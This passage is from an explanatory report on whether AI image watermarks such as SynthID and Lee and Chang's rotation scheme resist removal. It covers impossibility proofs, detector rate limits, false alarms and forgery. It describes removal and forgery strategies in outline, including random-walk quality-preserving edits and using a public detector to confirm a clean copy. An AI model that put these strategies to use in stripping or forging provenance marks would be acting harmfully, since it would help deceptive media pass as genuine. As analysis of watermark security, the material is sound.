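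The targeted attack relies on an exposed boundary, so it was bound to lose its advantage against the new scheme. The attack that had recovered the old rotation was a harder test, but its estimates had a similarity of at most 0.01 to the new scheme's true directions, about what guessing would give. The mark also survived regeneration at three strengths. Image quality was nearly the same as without a watermark, and watermarking added a fraction of a second per image on Stable Diffusion 2.1.

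### Where the theorem stops

The theorem covers changes to the latent, but a real attacker changes pixels, and the detector must then invert the altered image. Lee and Chang treat ordinary inversion errors as random noise. Their proof does not cover attacks that exploit the inversion process, and they tested the targeted attack by sending altered latents straight to the detector without turning them back into images.

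The theorem also doesn't guarantee that random noise will fail. By the formula above, noise of length 136 flips about 26% of the signs, which is as much as the 512-bit version can tolerate. The proof therefore gives little assurance against an attack that replaces most of the starting noise. Lee and Chang tried a regeneration attack from 2023 that Tree-Ring had already resisted, but they didn't test MarkNull or NFPA, both of which reduced Gaussian Shading to the level of guessing or below.

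The proof also doesn't cover an attacker who adapts each query to earlier answers. Lee and Chang think such an attacker could probably recover the long-term rotation, but only with on the order of d² queries. Rate limits would slow the attack, because adaptive queries have to wait for earlier answers and so are harder to spread across many accounts. They expect that a scheme secure against this attacker couldn't use a long-term rotation, but they haven't worked out how the detector would then find the fresh rotation.

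Finally, the proof assumes a secure code, but the tests used the PRC watermark's implementation, which its designers had warned against relying on for undetectability. No outsider is known to have attacked the new scheme, so it too counts as untested.

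## Do designers still promise security, or only a higher cost of removal?

Every proof of robustness described so far limits how much the attacker may change the image or its latent. In *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), Zhang, Edelman and colleagues prove a theorem suggesting that designers can't avoid some limit of this kind. They call a watermark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without significantly lowering the quality of the output, and weak if it only has to resist a specified set of changes. Even Lee and Chang's scheme, with its secret rotations, is weak by this definition, because its theorem applies only to changes of limited size.

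### The case against strong watermarks

The theorem states that an efficient attacker can remove any watermark from a generative model's output under two assumptions. The attacker must be able to score how well an output answers the prompt. The attacker must also be able to make small random changes that often preserve quality and can lead, over a reasonable number of steps, from one good output to almost any other.

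An attacker who has neither the key nor any knowledge of the watermarking method can start from a watermarked image and change it in small steps, rejecting any step that lowers its quality score. After enough steps, the result is close to a random choice from all the good images for that prompt, whatever the starting image. A detector that flagged many such results would also flag many images that never had a watermark, so its false positive rate would be too high.

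The argument works because the attacker can use any unwatermarked picture that answers the prompt equally well, and doesn't have to recover the original without its watermark. The argument doesn't apply to a prompt with only one good answer, but nobody could watermark that answer either, since watermarking requires some freedom to vary the output.

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on text, where on average it brought three watermarks for language models below the usual detection threshold. A small language model made the changes, and GPT-3.5 and reward models, which are trained to grade answers, rejected those that lowered quality. In direct comparisons, GPT-4, which played no part in the attack, preferred the originals only slightly, by less than 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1. The team expected the assumptions to become easier to meet as models improve, because a model that can produce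 good outputs can usually recognise them too.

Watermark designers can still dispute the second assumption, since the experiments don't show how many steps an image would need. They can also dispute what counts as success. An attacker who wants a picture of a politician taking a bribe may accept any convincing version, but one who has altered a particular photograph needs that photograph. The attacker could demand a closer likeness, but this would leave fewer acceptable pictures and could make it harder to move between them.

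The theorem also does not quantify how much effort removal takes. Zhang and colleagues accept that weak watermarks can keep AI output out of training data, help trace exact copies and make misinformation more expensive to produce, but they add that such marks "will not foil a determined attacker".

### What SynthID's designers aim for

Google DeepMind's designers make a similarly limited claim for SynthID, the watermark on all of Google's AI-generated images. Gowal and colleagues write that perfect security is impossible, so they concentrated on making the main attacks "as difficult and expensive as possible". They aim to make attacks computationally infeasible "at scale" for people without a copy of the model. Someone could still spend hours removing the watermark from one image without defeating that goal, and one image may be enough for a hoax.

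As a first defence, SynthID's designers train it on ordinary edits, and they can add adversarial training. They also checked that it withstood weak, readily available regeneration models. Where possible, they defend against stronger attackers than they expect, but they warn that resisting many kinds of attack at once either reduces performance or requires a more visible mark.

The designers want the same prompt and random seed to always give the same picture with the same mark. Otherwise, an attacker could compare copies with different marks and learn about the watermark. But an attacker may also be able to guess what a very simple or predictable picture looks like without its mark, so the designers want the mark to vary randomly between pictures that are similar but not identical.

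To make forgery harder, the designers tie each mark to the content of its image. Training penalises a mark that still works after someone moves it to another image. They also explored keeping a database of fingerprints, which are short numerical summaries of each image that Google's models generate. A real photograph with a forged mark would then fail the check, because its fingerprint would match nothing in the database. However, fingerprints cost money to store, and accidental matches become more common as the database grows.

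An operator can also protect the system by limiting access to the detector, giving the encoder only to trusted customers, and keeping pairs of marked and unmarked images private. If the models were public, attackers could remove marks much more easily, and Gowal and colleagues say that open models still need better security.

Designers can also update the decoder when a new attack appears, but they can't update the marks in images that people have already shared. If an attack exploits a weakness in how the encoder writes the mark, a new encoder protects only new images, and the detector must still recognise the old version. By October 2026 Google had marked more than 180 billion images and videos, so a flaw of this kind would leave many exposed.

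The published results are strong for ordinary edits. Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, a version of SynthID for partner companies, on 10,000 photographs with 30 kinds of edit. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it detected 99.72% of the marks when each edit was at its most severe, compared with 83.37% for the next best system. The paper gives no comparable figures for regeneration or adversarial attacks.

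Reports from outside Google are mixed and less precise. The headline of Ars Technica's *Google's SynthID watermark is hard to break* (2026) adds that the watermark "doesn't solve AI misinformation". A French account of the article, *Le filigrane SynthID de Google est difficile à contourner*, describes the watermark as particularly resistant to edits and compression, the mildest of the four tests. Earlier in the year, a software developer said he had reverse-engineered SynthID and could strip the mark or insert it into other images. Google denied this, and Weatherbed's *Has Google's AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?* (2026) answers "Kind of, but not really." None of these reports documents an adaptive attack that outsiders tried and failed to carry out.

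### How far the claims have changed

When DeepMind launched SynthID in August 2023, Gowal and Kohli (2023) wrote in *Identifying AI-generated images with SynthID* that it "isn't foolproof against extreme image manipulations". For SynthID, then, the record doesn't support the view that designers first promised security and lowered their ambitions after attackers broke their schemes.

Tom Goldstein, one of Tree-Ring's designers, was equally modest that autumn. "It's OK to have a system that can only detect some things," he told Wired in the article that TRAILS reposted. The article describes his view as "harm reduction," meaning that watermarking would catch fakery by less skilled people even if experts could evade it.

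The bigger change is in what Google says about images in which the detector finds no watermark. In 2023 Gowal and Kohli said such an image was "unlikely" to come from Imagen, the Google generator that SynthID then covered. Google's current guidance is that a missing mark doesn't entirely rule out AI. The earlier statement concerns one generator and the newer one concerns AI in general, but the newer one gives readers less reason to feel reassured when the detector finds nothing.

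Other designers still seek guarantees, as in the work on certified radii and secret rotations. They specify the attacker and the size of change they consider, and none of them promises a strong watermark. SynthID's designers offer no theorem about removal and rely instead on training, secrecy and restricted access.

Any added difficulty may also be temporary. Bars Juhasz, co-founder of Undetectable, a company that helps people evade AI detectors, said in the article on TRAILS that firms like his could already offer quick watermark removal. He had a product to sell, but his claim is plausible because an attack that takes experts months to develop may take only seconds to run once it is built into a tool.

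### Does an unreliable mark carry any information?

Soheil Feizi, whose team broke Tree-Ring, disagreed with people who say that an unreliable watermark still provides "some information". "The argument here is that it actually provides zero information," he said in Tech Brew's *Is trying to watermark AI images a losing battle?*

An example shows when he would be right. Suppose we have 1,000 images, half real and half AI-made, so without a detector each has a 50% chance of being AI-made. Suppose also that every AI image starts with a mark and that the detector makes no errors of its own. The first three rows below vary only how many marks attackers remove, and the last two change other conditions.

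| Situation | Chance that a marked image is AI-made | Chance that an unmarked image is AI-made |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody removes a mark | 100% | 0% |
| Attackers remove 10% of marks | 100% | 9% |
| Attackers remove 90% of marks | 100% | 47% |
| Half of the AI images never had a mark, and nobody removes any | 100% | 33% |
| Attackers remove 90% of marks and forge marks on 50 real images | 50% | 50% |

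With 10% of marks removed, 50 of the 550 unmarked images (9%) are AI-made. With 90% removed, 450 of 950 (47%) are, so a missing mark is almost no evidence either way. Removal alone doesn't make a mark that is present any less informative. Feizi's "zero information" claim holds only if attackers also forge marks, as in the last row, where real and AI images are equally likely to have one. His team had also demonstrated forgery, so he had grounds for the worry. Still, the claim is too strong for a watermark that attackers can remove but can't easily forge.

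The averages also overstate how well watermarking works, because people don't remove marks at random. Suppose the 50 unmarked images in the second row are the 50 made to deceive. The detector still catches 90% of AI images, but it misses all the deceptive ones, which matter most. Watermarking works on people who are careless or have nothing to hide, but fails on those determined to remove the mark, so an unmarked image that would help someone's campaign deserves more suspicion than the 9% suggests.

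Ziv (2026) argues in *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire* that these tools may leave people worse off by giving them false confidence in content marked as genuine. That danger depends heavily on how a company words its results.

### Two layers, and silence when both are missing

OpenAI adopted SynthID for its images in May 2026. It had already attached metadata under C2PA, an industry standard for recording a file's origin and edits, with a cryptographic signature that lets software check who issued the record. According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), C2PA can carry more detail than SynthID, but SynthID can preserve a signal when the metadata is lost.

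Combining a watermark with C2PA metadata helps most against accidental loss. An attacker can easily strip the metadata, so the watermark is the only real obstacle to removal. Metadata protects better against forgery, because a false C2PA record needs a valid signature, whereas a forged watermark only has to pass the decoder's check.

If OpenAI's checking tool finds neither signal, it reports no conclusion about whether OpenAI's tools made the image. According to OpenAI's help page, a signal can be missing because the image is older than the watermark or came from an unsupported product, or because ordinary cropping or compression damaged the mark. This caution follows from the example above, where a missing mark is weak evidence unless almost all AI images start with one and keep it.

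Detector coverage is still far from complete. Google's detector recognises SynthID marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, with Apple to follow (Constantin, 2026, *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio*). Other companies use other methods. In July 2026, Reuters found that Meta's own checker missed the company's AI images after they were cropped.

### Opening the detector

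A watermark doesn't help readers if only the company can check it. Gowal and colleagues described a detector available to trusted testers, but Google opened it to the public on 7 October 2026, as Kohli (2026) announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*. Anyone with a Google, OpenAI or Apple account can now upload a file and check it for a watermark.

Attackers can also use Google's public SynthID Detector, but Google has limited how much it helps them. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, reports daily limits and a ban on bulk checking by software. For images, the site returns only whether it found a mark, which gives an attacker less information than a score would. The Gemini app, which also checks for SynthID, allows about 10 images a day, according to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and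 audio*. At that rate, one account would need more than 70,000 years to make the about 268 million queries needed by the attack that recovered a secret rotation from a different watermark.

Rate limits do much less against an attacker who only wants to check whether a removal has worked. If each attempt independently has a one in five chance of success, an attacker who makes ten attempts has an 89% chance of at least one clean copy and can use the detector to find it. With a private detector, the attacker would have to publish the picture without knowing whether the removal had worked. Rate limits are also weaker if an attacker can open many accounts, and OpenAI lets organisations apply for higher limits on its checking service.

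Public use also makes false alarms a bigger problem. Google's tools already handle more than a million checks a day. At the 0.1% false positive rate of the published SynthID-O tests, a million unmarked files would produce about 1,000 false alarms. The public site may use a much stricter threshold, but Rijo found no accuracy figures in the documents for it. According to the site's FAQ, the detector can very occasionally flag a file that never had a mark.

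Two weeks after the opening, Full Fact (2026) reported that the detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said this was wrong. Google then updated the detector, which it could do because it still controls the decoder, unlike the marks already in circulation.

European law is likely to push more companies towards public checking. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI output so that software can detect it as artificial. The marking must be robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, taking account of cost and the state of the art, so the Act doesn't require a mark that nobody can remove. Goedecke (2026), in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*, points to a commitment in the European Commission's code of practice under which companies would have to offer free checking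 to everyone in the EU. Designers who rely partly on restricting access to the detector will lose some of that protection.
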